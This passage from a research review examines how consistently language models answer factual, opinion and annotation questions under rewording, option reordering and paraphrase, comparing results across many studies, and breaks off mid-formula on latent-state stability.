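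There is some reason to suspect this. The most common answer to a question is at least as common as the correct one, so average accuracy can't exceed average consistency. A consistency of 0.485 would therefore mean that the models got at most 48.5% of the reordered exam questions right. That is surprisingly low for a set that includes school science, though very small models might do that badly. In *Artificial Societies Benchmark*, Chidichimo, Jung and colleagues (2026) reversed the options of a survey question about attention to politics and found much smaller effects in several recent models. The share choosing a given answer moved by at most half a percentage point for GPT-5.6 Sol, Llama 4 Scout and Qwen, but by about 10.6 points for Mistral Small. Excluding option order reduces the overall gap that Kamal and colleagues found from 0.062 to 0.046.

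### Testing the gap

To check that the gap wasn't due to chance, Kamal and colleagues used generalized estimating equations, a form of regression for data that come in clusters. Each data point is the answer to one version of one question, and the outcome is whether it matches that question's most common answer. Answers to different versions of the same question tend to be similar, so 50 versions of one question carry less information than one version each of 50 questions. The method accounts for this similarity, whereas an ordinary regression would treat all the answers as independent and overstate the certainty of the result.

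The outcome measures stability, so an effect of question type on it is the kind of moderation Liu proposed. The effect was highly significant (χ² = 256, p ≈ 10⁻⁵⁷), and its size depended on the kind of change (χ² = 175, p ≈ 10⁻³⁵). More questions from the same six datasets would therefore almost certainly show a gap too. The results are much weaker evidence about factual and opinion questions in general, because there are only three datasets of each type and they differ in many ways besides type.

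The models also differed. For each model and dataset, Kamal and colleagues tested how much consistency depended on the kind of change:

| χ² for kind of change | ARC | MMLU | CulturalBench | Political Compass | ValueBench | World Values Survey |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma | 192 | 97 | 280 | 757 | 994 | 1,147 |
| Llama | 281 | 333 | 331 | 1,367 | 1,766 | 1,633 |
| Mistral | 504 | 315 | 450 | 1,277 | 1,659 | 2,245 |
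| Qwen | 1,007 | 221 | 408 | 173 | 503 | 588 |

The values measure how unevenly the seven changes affected a model, and they grow with the number of questions, so they are only a rough guide to instability. For Gemma, Llama and Mistral, every opinion dataset has a higher value than every factual one. Qwen is an exception, with its highest value on school science and its lowest on the Political Compass. Kamal and colleagues report lower average consistency on opinion questions for all four families, including Qwen. But their summary of the effect by dataset repeats the Gemma row exactly without naming the model, so readers who rely on it will miss the Qwen exception.

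### From opinions to labels

None of these models labelled a text. An annotator deciding whether a senator's tweet is populist has the tweet to read and usually a definition to apply, but a model asked whether it agrees with a political statement has neither. Kamal and colleagues suggest that the model may then treat the wording or the order of the options as a hint about how to respond. If so, answers to opinion questions could be much less stable than interpretive labels assigned with a good codebook. They could also be more stable than labels for long, ambiguous texts, and the experiment can't settle either comparison.

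The answer scales also differ, since the options in an exam question are usually separate claims, while those in a survey are often degrees of agreement. The consistency ratio counts a move from "agree" to "strongly agree" as a complete change of answer, although the opinion has hardly changed. This exact matching may make opinions look less steady than they are. Liu's partial credit had the opposite effect on factual labels, making them look steadier than they were.

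A question can have a fixed answer without being knowledge-anchored. *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) reports that, on tests with fixed answers, models gave the same answer to every paraphrase of about 70 to 85% of questions. Consistency was lowest on RACE, a reading-comprehension test, as the moderator hypothesis predicts, because the answers depend on reading a passage. But consistency was also low on OpenBookQA, which tests elementary science.

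Recent models can also answer opinion questions very consistently. Chidichimo and colleagues had nine models answer questions about values while simulating survey respondents. Eight gave the same answer to equivalent wordings 100% of the time, and the ninth, Llama 4 Scout, did so about 90% of the time. People did so about 85% of the time. Simulating respondents may have made the models more consistent, so this result doesn't directly contradict Kamal and colleagues. But for the eight models whose opinion answers never changed, factual answers could not be more consistent.

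*Language Non-Invariance in the Ideological Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) compares the official wording of the Political Compass with a paraphrase. Across the test's 62 statements, the models' average answers under the two wordings correlated at 0.92 in English, 0.93 in Spanish and 0.94 in French. These correlations suggest that the general pattern of opinions was stable, but they are weaker evidence that individual answers were. The correlation would still be 1 if the paraphrase moved every answer one step towards "agree".

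### Earlier comparisons by type of task

The idea that stored knowledge steadies a model's output is older than Liu's paper. Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *ProSA*, measured sensitivity with a score they call PromptSensiScore. For each request, it is the average difference in performance between every pair of prompts:

S = Σ |Y(pᵢ) − Y(pⱼ)| / (number of pairs).

Y is 1 for a correct response and 0 for an incorrect one. For open-ended requests, Y is a quality score between 0 and 1. Twelve prompts form 66 pairs. If one prompt produces a wrong answer and the rest produce right ones, 11 of the 66 pairs differ and the score is 0.17. If three prompts produce wrong answers, 27 pairs differ and the score is 0.41. The score for a dataset is the average over its requests.

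Zhuo and colleagues then compared types of task, using 500 demanding user requests from the Arena Hard Auto benchmark. GPT-4 models wrote two rewordings of each request, five models responded to all three versions, and another GPT-4 model graded the responses. An algorithm grouped the requests into 20 topics. Requests about IT problems and business solutions were among the least sensitive to rewording, while data visualisation and scripting requests were among the most sensitive. The researchers attribute this difference to the less sensitive topics' reliance on knowledge. They also found that models were less sensitive to rewording when they were more confident.

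The explanation is plausible, but length could produce the same pattern. A script has many places where two versions can diverge, and one bug can ruin it, whereas business advice can vary a lot and remain equally good. The topics also averaged only 25 requests each. Across the whole benchmark, rewording changed a response's score by 0.25 to 0.27 on average, nearly as much as the 0.275 average difference between responses from the small and the large Llama 3. Some of that change may come from inconsistent grading. The result is little more than a reason to test whether knowledge stabilises labels.

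Kim (2025), in *DETAIL Matters*, seems to have found the opposite. Kim had GPT-4 write 30 reasoning tasks and then rewrite each in vaguer terms, and tested GPT-4 and o3-mini, a smaller OpenAI model, on both versions. Replacing the vague prompts with the detailed ones raised accuracy from 0.45 to 0.92 on mathematical problems, from 0.50 to 0.86 on logic puzzles and from 0.48 to 0.77 on questions about code. The gain was 0.08 on common-sense questions and only 0.02, from 0.52 to 0.54, on decision-making, the category closest to judgement. If these gains are read as a measure of prompt sensitivity, judgement would be the most stable kind of task.

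But adding detail differs from rewording because it changes the information in the prompt. Kim's instructions for writing the vaguer versions said to "remove guidance and constraints", and the average prompt shrank from 124 tokens (words or pieces of words) to 57. Removing a constraint can change the right answer. A 60-kilometre drive at 40 kilometres an hour takes 100 minutes with a ten-minute stop and 90 without it. If the vague version omits the stop, a model that answers 90 is marked wrong even though its answer is correct for the question it was given. Large gains in mathematics therefore show mainly that mathematical problems need their details. The equivalent in annotation would be adding a definition to the codebook rather than rewording one.

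The small gain on decision-making doesn't show that the answers were stable. Two sets of answers could be 52% and 54% correct and still differ in correctness on as many as 94% of items. Each category contained only six tasks, and nobody checked the tasks or their answer keys by hand.

### Newer models on questions with fixed answers

In *Brittlebench*, Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) tested commercial and open models on six multiple-choice benchmarks, including MMLU and ARC. Paraphrasing the questions lowered the accuracy of Claude Opus 4.5, a leading Anthropic model from late 2025, by at most 0.4 percentage points on average. Among the larger open models, Qwen 3 32B lost 0.5 points, Llama 3.3 70B lost 0.9 and Llama 3.1 70B lost nothing. GPT-5, run with minimal reasoning, lost 5.7. Typos, missing words and stray spaces lowered accuracy more, by up to 6.5 points for Claude and 9.3 for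 GPT-5. GPT-4o wrote the paraphrases, and Romanou and colleagues point out that a model's rewriting may make a question easier by standardising its language. Human rewordings could therefore have a larger effect.

A small loss of accuracy can also hide many changed answers. In *Same Question, Different Answers*, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) found that paraphrasing usually changed average accuracy by 5 points or less, but the answers to up to 23% of questions switched between right and wrong.

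Romanou and colleagues tried to capture such switches by splitting the variance of the right-or-wrong scores into two parts:

total variance = variance between questions + average variance within a question.

The first part is large when some questions are reliably easy and others reliably hard. The second is large when a model answers the same question correctly under one version and incorrectly under another. The brittleness score is the second part's share of the total. The score was about half for most of the open models and more than a quarter for the two commercial models. It exceeded half on MMLU and on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science, and was lower on LogiQA, which tests reasoning about short passages.

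Brittleness, the within-question share of total variance, depends on how hard the questions are as well as on how often answers switch. The high shares on MMLU and GPQA may therefore not count against the hypothesis, even though both tests depend heavily on knowledge. Suppose a model always gets 90% of one test right and gets the other 10% right under half of the prompts. The within-question variance is 0.1 × 0.25 = 0.025 and the total is 0.95 × 0.05 = 0.0475, so brittleness is 53%. On a second test, it always gets 40% right, always gets 40% wrong, and switches on the remaining 20%. The within-question variance is 0.05 and the total is 0.25, so brittleness is 20%, although twice as many questions are unstable. Romanou and colleagues attribute the high shares on MMLU and GPQA to models having reached similar levels on them. The score also misses switches from one wrong answer to another, which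 would still change the label in annotation.

The best evidence on the strongest models of late 2026 comes from *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026). The exam contains 136 sets of four closely related questions, all meant to be easy for people. Kelly and colleagues ran 18 models on each question six times. The five best models answered 96 to 98% of questions correctly on a single try. Kelly and colleagues also estimated how often a model would answer all four questions in a set correctly, four times each. The same five models averaged 86% on this measure, with GPT-6.2 Astra highest at 92%. More than half of the sets involved images, which caused most of the errors. On the text-only sets, the nine best models scored between 83 and 97%.

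A model with about 97% accuracy per try and randomly scattered errors would meet the standard of sixteen correct answers in a row only about 60% of the time. The best models did much better because their errors were concentrated on a few questions and they were almost perfectly reliable on the rest. Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one earlier model had got wrong, so ordinary questions should produce fewer failures.

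These scores, however, reflect more than sensitivity to wording. The four questions in a set share a task but can have different correct answers, because some versions rename the things in the question or change a picture. Averaged over the 18 models, about half of the shortfall came from questions that a model got right on some tries and wrong on others with the same prompt. The test also mixes knowledge with interpretation. Its category for reasoning and language covers recognising sarcasm and implied meaning as well as checking whether an event ever happened.

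## Stability across real social-science labelling tasks

Exam questions and attitude surveys give a model no text to label, so they are only indirect evidence about annotation. Several research groups have measured stability on real social-science labelling tasks, using tweets, news articles, speeches and survey answers. Most of these tasks are interpretive, but a few have factual answers, and one of the factual tasks was among the least stable.

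### Twelve tasks under machine-written paraphrases

Barrie and colleagues ran one of the largest of these tests, collecting about 3.1 million labels from OpenAI's GPT-3.5, which is now several generations old. They set two tasks on each of six datasets. For every task, they first ran a single prompt 30 times on the same texts. Then a separate model, PEGASUS, paraphrased the prompt ten times at each of 25 temperature settings, and GPT-3.5 labelled the texts under every paraphrase. Barrie and colleagues treated each run or paraphrase as another human coder and calculated Krippendorff's alpha across them.

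PEGASUS's temperature controls how far the paraphrases stray from the original prompt. Low temperatures produce close rewordings, but high ones can produce garbled text or change the meaning, so only the low settings test sensitivity to wording alone. The closing instruction, listing the permitted answers (such as 0 for Democrat and 1 for Republican), stayed the same throughout.

Most of the twelve tasks reached high agreement when the prompt stayed the same. With close paraphrases, agreement on seven of the twelve either soon fell below an alpha of 0.8, a common threshold for strong agreement between human coders, or varied widely between settings.

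| Texts | First task | Second task | Fragile under close paraphrases |
|---|---|---|---|
| US senators' tweets | Author's party | Populist language or not | Neither |
| UK party manifestos | Left or right | Left to right, 1 to 10 | Neither |
| *New York Times* articles | Tone, all articles | Tone, short articles only | Both |
| Tweets about Donald Trump | For or against | For, against or neither | Both |
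| British survey answers on the most important issue | 6 issues | 12 issues | Both |
| Profiles of US voters | Biden or Trump, from 8 facts | Biden or Trump, from 6 facts | Second only |

The two tasks using senators' tweets come closest to a direct test of the moderator hypothesis, because only the question changes, from a fact (the author's party) to an interpretation (populism). Neither task is among the fragile ones, although the prompt did not define populism. If interpretation made labels much more sensitive to wording, the difference should have appeared here. Populism stood out only in the repeated runs, where the estimate of agreement took longer to settle than on most tasks.

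Six of the nine interpretive tasks were fragile, compared with one of the three factual tasks. The hypothesis predicts a difference in this direction, but the count is weak evidence because the tasks come in pairs that share texts and the three factual tasks use only two datasets.

### Thin inputs, overlapping labels and malformed answers

Each voter profile describes one respondent to the American National Election Study, and the model must infer whether that person voted for Biden or Trump in 2020. The full profile includes the person's party and ideology, and the reduced profile omits them. Although how someone voted is a fact, the reduced profiles produced the lowest agreement of any task when the prompt stayed the same, and agreement fell quickly when PEGASUS paraphrased the prompt.

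Barrie and colleagues repeated the test with a better model, GPT-4o mini, on the four tasks that were least stable after they had discarded badly formatted answers. Labels generally became more stable, but those for the reduced profiles stayed about as unstable as before.

A defender of the hypothesis could reply that this task is not really knowledge-anchored, because the model never stored an anonymous respondent's vote, only general associations between people's traits and their politics. That is reasonable, but it changes the hypothesis. Stability would then depend on whether the model has stored the relevant fact, and a researcher cannot tell that from the type of task. When the task is to fact-check an obscure claim, for example, the model may or may not have stored the relevant fact.

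Issue coding was unstable because GPT-3.5 often broke the required answer format. The survey answers averaged only about two tokens, and the prompt asked for arbitrary code numbers, such as 48 for coronavirus and 15 for Europe. If one paraphrase produces "48" and another produces "Coronavirus", a comparison of the raw answers counts a disagreement even though the category is the same. When Barrie and colleagues discarded malformed answers, agreement rose sharply for both the 6-issue and the 12-issue version, and they concluded that formatting was the main problem. The same filter did little to raise agreement for the reduced voter profiles. Filtering may somewhat overstate the stability of the issue labels, because the model may have broken the format most often when no category fitted well.

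Before filtering, the 12-issue version was less stable than the 6-issue one. Barrie and colleagues attribute this to overlapping categories. The longer list has separate entries for the economy in general, inflation and living costs, so an answer like "prices" is easy to understand but could go under at least two of them.

The labels for the articles' tone may have been unstable partly because of a flaw in the prompt. The main instruction asks whether the sentiment is "positive or negative", but the closing instruction adds a code for neutral. A paraphrase that gives more emphasis to the main instruction could plausibly lead the model to label borderline articles positive or negative instead of neutral.

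By contrast, placing manifestos on a ten-point left-right scale was one of the most stable tasks in the repeated runs, although it is plainly interpretive. The alpha for this task treats near misses as small disagreements, which raises the score, but it also corrects for chance agreement. A vague construct can evidently produce stable labels if the texts give the model enough information.

Some boundaries between labels are conventions that a model cannot infer. In *Navigating the Prompt Space*, Gunes, Florczak and Yildirim (2026) had GPT-4o and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash sort the titles of congressional bills into policy topics. The codebook places abortion bills under civil rights, but the models often chose health, so the researchers added a note about abortion to some prompts. Without such a note, a model might choose health under every wording, which would be a stable error, or switch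 between the two topics as the wording changes. The kind of task is the same in both cases, and the outcome depends on how strongly the model associates abortion with health.

### Texts that divide human coders

The fragile tasks suggest that labels become unstable when more than one is plausible. Nakamura and colleagues tested a version of this idea on individual texts. They drew 100 texts from each of the 14 political science studies they replicated, and 13 models and three human coders applied the same codebook to each set, answering yes or no. The coders were political science doctoral students who did not practise together or discuss hard cases, so they probably disagreed more often than a trained team would. All the tasks are interpretive because they require comparing a text with a definition.

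The researchers measured prompt sensitivity by including or omitting each of six prompt components: a role for the model, a definition of the topic, classification rules, the wording of the labels, a description of the original study and its data, and an instruction to reason step by step. This makes 2⁶ = 64 prompts. They differ in content as well as wording, so rewording alone would probably have changed fewer labels.

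For each text, the researchers calculated the Gini impurity of the 64 labels:

G = 2p(1 − p),

where p is the share of prompts that produce "yes". G is 0 if all the prompts produce the same label, 0.375 if 48 of the 64 do, and 0.5 if they split evenly. It is also the probability that two prompts picked at random produce different labels (if the same prompt can come up twice). The table shows the average for texts on which the three coders were unanimous and for texts on which they split. It separates the seven studies in which the coders agreed more (alpha above 0.4) from the seven in which they agreed less.

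| Model | More reliable studies, coders unanimous | More reliable studies, coders split | Less reliable studies, coders unanimous | Less reliable studies, coders split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.072 | 0.137 | 0.095 | 0.196 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.058 | 0.157 | 0.071 | 0.132 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.084 | 0.181 | 0.108 | 0.235 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.186 | 0.173 | 0.217 | 0.190 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.053 | 0.161 | 0.056 | 0.131 |
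| Qwen2.5 14B | 0.037 | 0.135 | 0.040 | 0.111 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 0.041 | 0.165 | 0.055 | 0.177 |

For every model except Mistral 7B, labels were about two to four times as sensitive to the prompt on texts the human coders disagreed about as on texts they labelled unanimously. Switching between two randomly chosen prompts changed the label from GPT-OSS 20B, an open model from OpenAI, on about 4 to 6% of the unanimous texts and 17 to 18% of the others. Mistral 7B, the oldest model in the study, agreed least with the human coders, and its labels were unstable on both kinds of text. This suggests that the model's weakness affected its stability more than the difficulty of the text did.

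For the six other models, stability was more closely related to whether people agreed on a particular text than to whether they agreed on the task as a whole. Among unanimous texts, these models were almost as stable in the less reliable studies as in the more reliable ones, with differences of at most 0.024. Within each group of studies, stability differed by at least 0.06 between unanimous and split texts.

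The true relationship may be stronger, because agreement among three coders measures ambiguity only crudely. If a text is so unclear that each coder in effect chooses between two labels at random, all three will still agree a quarter of the time, and the text will count as clear. On the other hand, many unanimous texts probably have nothing to do with the category, and the model would label them correctly with any prompt. Part of the contrast would then be between irrelevant and relevant texts.

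Some models changed their labels on ambiguous texts even when the prompt stayed the same. The researchers ran each open model ten times with the same prompt at a temperature of 1, which allows a good deal of randomness. GPT-OSS 20B changed its label at least once on 41% of split texts and 11% of unanimous ones. Llama 3.1 8B did so on 31% and 13%. The two Gemma models and Qwen2.5 7B rarely changed a label on either, so repeated runs would not have revealed which texts were sensitive to the prompt.

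People also disagreed more about the texts that divided the models. Nakamura and colleagues recruited 165 crowd workers to label 20 texts per study, half from those on which an original set of ten models had agreed most and half from those on which they had agreed least. The crowd workers' average Gini impurity was 0.24 on the high-agreement texts and 0.38 on the low-agreement texts. For two of the studies, specialists with doctorates in political science labelled the same 20 texts. Pairs of specialists still agreed less often on the low-agreement texts (60% of the time) than on the high-agreement texts (93%).

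To find out what makes these texts ambiguous, the researchers tried to predict disagreement from six features: length, rare words, hedging, negation, typographical and similar defects, and pronouns that could refer to more than one thing. Only length had a clear effect, and only on the human coders. Nakamura and colleagues suggest that ambiguity depends on how a passage relates to the coding rule. For example, one member of the British parliament thanked a colleague for "such an effective campaign". The sentence is clear, but coders still had to decide whether a conventional courtesy counts as emotive rhetoric, and the codebook evidently did not settle this for them.

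### Clarifying a codebook

To test whether the coding rules were part of the problem, Nakamura and colleagues tried a new codebook on one of the 14 studies, in which human coders using the original had reached an alpha of about 0.27. The task was to decide whether records of American foreign-policy discussions dealt with an adversary's domestic politics. The new codebook had clearer definitions, explicit rules about what to include and exclude, and guidance for mixed cases. Everyone then labelled the same 100 texts again.

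Agreement among the human coders rose to 0.64, and several recent models agreed with the humans at levels between 0.54 and 0.64. The two weakest models, Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5 7B, did worse with the longer instructions. The human coders' improvement is hard to interpret because they had written the new codebook and were seeing the texts for a second time. The crowd workers had neither advantage, and labels from a group of 12 who used the new codebook on 20 of the texts had an average Gini impurity of 0.29, compared with 0.42 for a group of 10 who used the old one.

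The task was just as interpretive after the revision as before it, so task type cannot explain the change. But the experiment covers only one study, and it measured agreement between annotators. Nobody reworded the two codebooks to see whether the clearer one also made each model's labels more stable. Errica and colleagues came closer to testing that with a one-sentence rule about dates, which made labels much steadier on the TREC questions where they had been least stable.

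### Changes to content and format

Studies of prompt design often combine rewording with changes to the task. Atreja, Ashkinaze and colleagues (2024) varied four features of the prompt separately in *Prompt Design Matters for Computational Social Science Tasks but in Unpredictable Ways*, so their effects can be compared. Three models from 2023 labelled comments as toxic or not, film reviews by sentiment (five labels), replies to rumours by stance (four labels) and headlines about gun violence by how they framed the issue (nine labels). The table shows how each change affected GPT-3.5's accuracy, in percentage points.

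| Change to the prompt | Toxicity | Sentiment | Rumour stance | News frames |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adding definitions | +3.7 | not tested | −0.3 | +14.6 |
| Asking for an explanation | −0.1 | −9.9 | +4.1 | −12.1 |
| Asking for numerical scores instead of a label | −5.4 | −10.5 | −16.4 | −14.2 |
| Shortening the wording by about half | −4.2 | +3.5 | −3.4 | −5.5 |

Only the last row resembles rewording, because the researchers checked that each shortened prompt kept all the information in the original. Shortening changed accuracy by 3 to 6 points on every task. The effects of the other changes varied much more and reached 16 points. Toxicity, which readers often dispute, was affected least overall, but it was also the only task with two labels, so the smaller effect may have little to do with the concept.

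More labels can change than the drop in accuracy suggests. Asking GPT-3.5 to explain its sentiment labels lowered accuracy by 10 points but raised the share of reviews it called neutral from 20% to 54%, compared with 18% in the answer key. A study of public opinion that used that prompt would report a largely indifferent public. The published version, *What's in a Prompt?* (2025), added GPT-4o to the comparison and again found that asking for an explanation could greatly change the distribution of labels.

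Malformed answers were a problem here too. Falcon 7B, a small open model, returned a usable answer on rumour stance 72% of the time when the prompt asked for a label and 17% when it asked for scores. Atreja and colleagues left unusable answers out of their accuracy figures. Counting them as changed labels would make the model look very sensitive to prompt wording, and a researcher might wrongly attribute that to the concept of stance.

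Camuffo and colleagues show that a small edit can shift a model's labels substantially when it changes the question. When the model chose between their two business plans, asking which was more likely to succeed and asking which was the better idea produced almost the same result, but asking which was better written moved the share choosing one plan by 12 to 13 percentage points. Telling the model to answer as an environmental activist instead of an investor moved the share by 69 points, and using the activist instead of a founder moved it by 85. These edits changed only a few words, but an activist and a founder could reasonably give different answers. Rewordings meant to preserve the meaning moved the share by at most 28 points.

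When the researchers sent GPT-4o the identical prompt 100 times, its probability of choosing the first plan ranged from 0.68 to 0.92. They averaged over 20 or more responses per prompt to reduce such noise, but a researcher who collects one label per text would still face it. All the comparisons also use the same pair of plans. If the two plans are closely matched, small edits will have large effects, and a more lopsided pair might have produced the same choice every time.

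Newer models seem less sensitive to presentation when the instructions are detailed. In *Much Ado about Prompting*, Çelebi and Penczynski (2026) turned three codebooks from experimental economics into prompts and varied their content separately from their presentation (formatting, framing and wording). One task was to identify promises in chat messages. The other two were to judge how many steps ahead a player was reasoning about other players' choices, a technical concept that models are less likely to have learned in training. Changing the presentation had no significant effect on the accuracy of GPT-5.4, an OpenAI model from March 2026, and only marginal effects on its smaller version. It affected the open Qwen 3.5 models more, but in no consistent direction. Çelebi and Penczynski conclude that sensitivity to presentation probably comes from vague prompts or small models.

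The models' prior knowledge did matter for content. Detailed instructions helped substantially with strategic reasoning, whereas the choice of model made more difference for promises. This fits a modest version of Liu's idea, in which a model's labels depend less on the instructions when it is familiar with the concept, even if the task is interpretive. But the study scored only messages on which two human annotators had agreed. Although this was necessary for measuring accuracy, it removed many of the ambiguous messages, for which Nakamura and colleagues' results suggest labels would be least stable.

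### Whether people shift too

Survey researchers have long known that people's answers also depend on how a question is worded. If human annotators change their labels when the instructions change, some of what looks like a defect in the model may come from the instructions or the task. Li, Papay and Klinger (2025), in *Are Humans as Brittle as Large Language Models?*, gave people and five open models the same altered instructions. People rated how offensive comments were and named the emotion in short descriptions of events. Each task had an original prompt and nine altered ones. Ten people labelled each text under each prompt, and no one saw more than one version of the same task.

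Li and colleagues compared the mix of labels under each altered prompt with the mix under the original, using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 when the two mixes are identical and grows as they differ more. It averaged 0.32 for people and 0.22 for the models. The higher average for people may partly reflect smaller samples rather than greater sensitivity to wording. Each human mix came from 10 responses and each model mix from 100, and two groups of ten people will rarely produce the same mix even with identical instructions.

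The standard deviation across prompts was 0.03 for people and 0.14 for the models. The human figure was almost the same whatever the researchers changed, so most of it is probably sampling noise. The models' figure depended heavily on what they changed. Replacing the labels had the largest effect, and reordering them also had a substantial effect.

Some changes did affect people. On offensiveness, their responses changed significantly when the researchers switched to a seven-point scale, used labels of different intensity, reversed the order of the labels, added definitions or asked for a confidence score. On emotion, their responses changed when numbers replaced the labels, when the labels contained typing errors and when the prompt told people to be careful. People saw only one synonym change, which replaced a conjunction such as "or" with "and", and it had no significant effect on either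 task.

These tests probably find significance too easily because they treat all the responses as independent. Each person labelled 20 texts, so one unusually strict annotator could affect 20 results. The synonym test also changes the wording very little, so the experiment gives little evidence of how people would respond to a full paraphrase.

The human results still help to interpret the model results. When a new scale or definition also changes people's labels, the two prompts probably describe different tasks, and a model that changes its labels may be following instructions. When people's labels stay the same but a model's change, the problem more likely lies with the model. By this standard, much of the instability that Atreja and colleagues found could reflect real changes to the task. However, Li and colleagues chose only subjective tasks, so their study cannot show whether people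 and models are both steadier on facts. They call for the same comparison on objective tasks.

### Ambiguity compared with task type

On current evidence, ambiguity predicts instability better than task type does. Nakamura and colleagues compared texts within the same studies, using the same codebooks, prompts and models, and found that labels were much less stable for ambiguous texts in six of the seven models. No comparison between factual and interpretive tasks has held as much constant. Barrie and colleagues' results also fit this pattern, since labels for manifestos were stable even though the task is interpretive, while labels for reduced voter profiles were unstable even though the answer is a fact.

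The voter profiles also show that "ambiguity" is too narrow a word for what makes labels unstable. The profiles are clear but contain too little information to determine the vote. An unclear passage, missing evidence, overlapping categories and a gap in the codebook all leave a model with more than one plausible label, and Barrie and colleagues argue that in such cases a small shift in the model's probabilities can change the answer. On this account, a model should label an obviously populist tweet more consistently than a factual claim about which it has little information.

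A researcher who knows only that a task is interpretive can say little about how stable its labels will be, because the proportion of ambiguous texts varies widely among interpretive tasks. The agreement rates that Nakamura and colleagues report imply that the three coders split on about 2 of the 100 texts when labelling negative campaigning and on about 70 when labelling emotive rhetoric.

None of these studies rules out a separate effect of stored knowledge. Ruling it out would require comparing fact-checks and interpretive tasks with equally ambiguous texts and prompts reworded in the same way, and none of the experiments does this. Matching the texts for ambiguity would be difficult, because human coders may disagree about a factual claim when they don't know the answer. The coders would need to see the evidence first, so that any remaining disagreement came from the claim or the grading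 scale. If the model's labels were still steadier on the fact-checks, stored knowledge would be a good explanation.

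## Whether factual answers survive rewording

The moderator hypothesis assumes that a fact stored in a model's weights will produce the same answer however someone phrases the question. Early language models often changed their answers when the wording changed. In *Measuring and Improving Consistency in Pretrained Language Models*, Elazar, Kassner and colleagues (2021) tested BERT and three related models, which predict missing words, on 328 fill-in-the-blank sentences covering 38 kinds of fact. For example, "Homeland premiered on" and "Homeland originally aired on" should both lead to the same television network. The models could choose only among plausible answers, such as the names of networks, which made the task easier. Even so, BERT-large, the most consistent of them, gave the same answer to two versions of a question only 61% of the time. It got about 48% of the facts right with a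 standard sentence, but only about 30% right with every version.

Knowledge of a fact improved BERT-large's consistency, which was 65% when at least one version of the question had produced the right answer, compared with 48% when none had. The real difference may be larger, because a model whose guesses vary is more likely to hit the right answer once, so some unstable guesses will have counted as knowledge. Even for facts counted as known, two versions of a question produced different answers about a third of the time.

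Later models can answer far more factual questions, and wording has little effect on their average scores. Faghih and colleagues tested 13 of them, from small open models to GPT-4.1, on paraphrases that had passed two automatic checks that the meaning was unchanged. On SimpleQA, a set of short but difficult factual questions, paraphrasing never lowered a model's accuracy by more than 2.4 percentage points. GPT-4.1's accuracy fell from 38.3% to 37.4%.

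Individual answers were less steady. The researchers graded each answer as right, wrong or not attempted. For GPT-3.5, the grade varied across wordings on 40% of SimpleQA questions and on 31% of questions from TruthfulQA, which tests common misconceptions. GPT-3.5 got only 9% of the SimpleQA questions right, so many of the changes in grade there were probably between wrong and not attempted. These percentages don't include changes from one wrong answer to another, because the grade stays the same.

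Faghih and colleagues take a right answer under at least one wording as a sign that the model has the knowledge. Similarly, *Hallucination-R1* (2026) suggests that a model that answers a question correctly but fails on a paraphrase may have the fact but be unable to produce it reliably. This reasoning is reasonable for open questions, where a lucky guess is unlikely. It doesn't carry over to labels, because a model that picked one of PolitiFact's six grades at random for each of ten wordings would be right at least once 84% of the time.

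### Facts a model has stored but cannot recall

A model can give a wrong answer because it never stored the fact or because the question didn't elicit it. To distinguish these causes, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They gave each model the passage leading up to a fact, cut off just before the answer, and asked the model to continue the passage or answer a question about it. They counted a fact as stored if most of the model's eight attempts at either task were right.

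The researchers then asked four questions about the same fact without showing the passage. Two followed the direction of the original text, such as where Oasis played their first gig, and two reversed it, such as which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club. In each direction, one question stayed close to Wikipedia's wording and the other used more natural language. They counted a model as knowing the fact only if it usually answered all four correctly.

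By this test, leading models of late 2025 such as GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro had stored 95 to 98% of the facts. But they could not recall 26 to 34% of them when they had to answer immediately, or 11 to 12% when they could reason first. Small models had failed to store many more of the facts, with 85% missing in the smallest version of Google's open Gemma 3 model and 23% in the largest.

Calderon and colleagues ran 104 statistical comparisons between the Wikipedia-like and the natural questions and found no significant differences after correcting for the number of tests. This supports the premise of Liu's hypothesis, at least for facts prominent enough to be in Wikipedia. But the tests compared the overall spread of scores under each phrasing, which can match even if the two phrasings lead to errors on different facts.

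The direction of the question made more difference. GPT-5 recalled 83% of its stored facts when the question followed the order of the original text and 74% when it reversed that order. When models had answer options to choose from, reverse questions were no harder for them than direct ones, so they could recognise answers that they couldn't produce. Labelling prompts also list the possible answers, but in a fact-check these are grades such as "half true", which don't help a model recall a fact such as the size of a state's budget.

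Researchers who want to label texts rarely have the passage from which a model learned a fact, so they need another way to find out which facts it has learned. *Do We Know What LLMs Don't Know?* (Zhao, Köksal and colleagues, 2025) compared six methods, such as checking how much probability a model assigns to its answer or asking whether it needs more information. The methods often contradicted one another. In the worst case, two of them agreed only 7% of the time on whether the model could answer a question. Some methods also depended heavily on the prompt. Zhao and colleagues asked Llama 3.1 8B, one of the models in Liu's experiment, whether it needed more information, first with a plain prompt and then with one that included a worked example. The model answered yes under both prompts for only 5% of the questions on which it answered yes under at least one.

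The same experiment gives some evidence of whether the answers themselves are stable. Zhao and colleagues looked at the MMLU exam questions that a method had classified as ones Llama 3.1 8B could answer under both an original and an altered prompt. Each row gives the range across the six methods.

| Change to the prompt | Questions with the same answer |
|---|---|
| Extra spaces | 92–96% |
| Typing errors | 89–95% |
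| Answer options in a different order | 70–82% |
| One worked example added | 67–71% |

These changes show that an answer can be fragile even when a method has classified it as known, although none of them is a paraphrase. The figures for option order may be less reliable. For OLMo 2 7B, another open model, agreement after reordering was between 10 and 26%, and 10% is below the 25% that random choice among four options would produce. The scoring may partly explain such low agreement.

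### Unstable states behind correct answers

In October 2026, Shi, Li and colleagues looked for signs of this fragility inside language models in *Do Correct Answers Have Stable Latent Knowledge Support?* They asked 16 open models about 2,592 facts and 1,819 mathematical problems, each in many versions, and recorded each model's internal state, a long list of numbers, just before it produced the first word of its answer. If a model represents a fact stably, this state should be much the same for every version of the question.

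Their score for each question is

stability = 1 / (1 + d),

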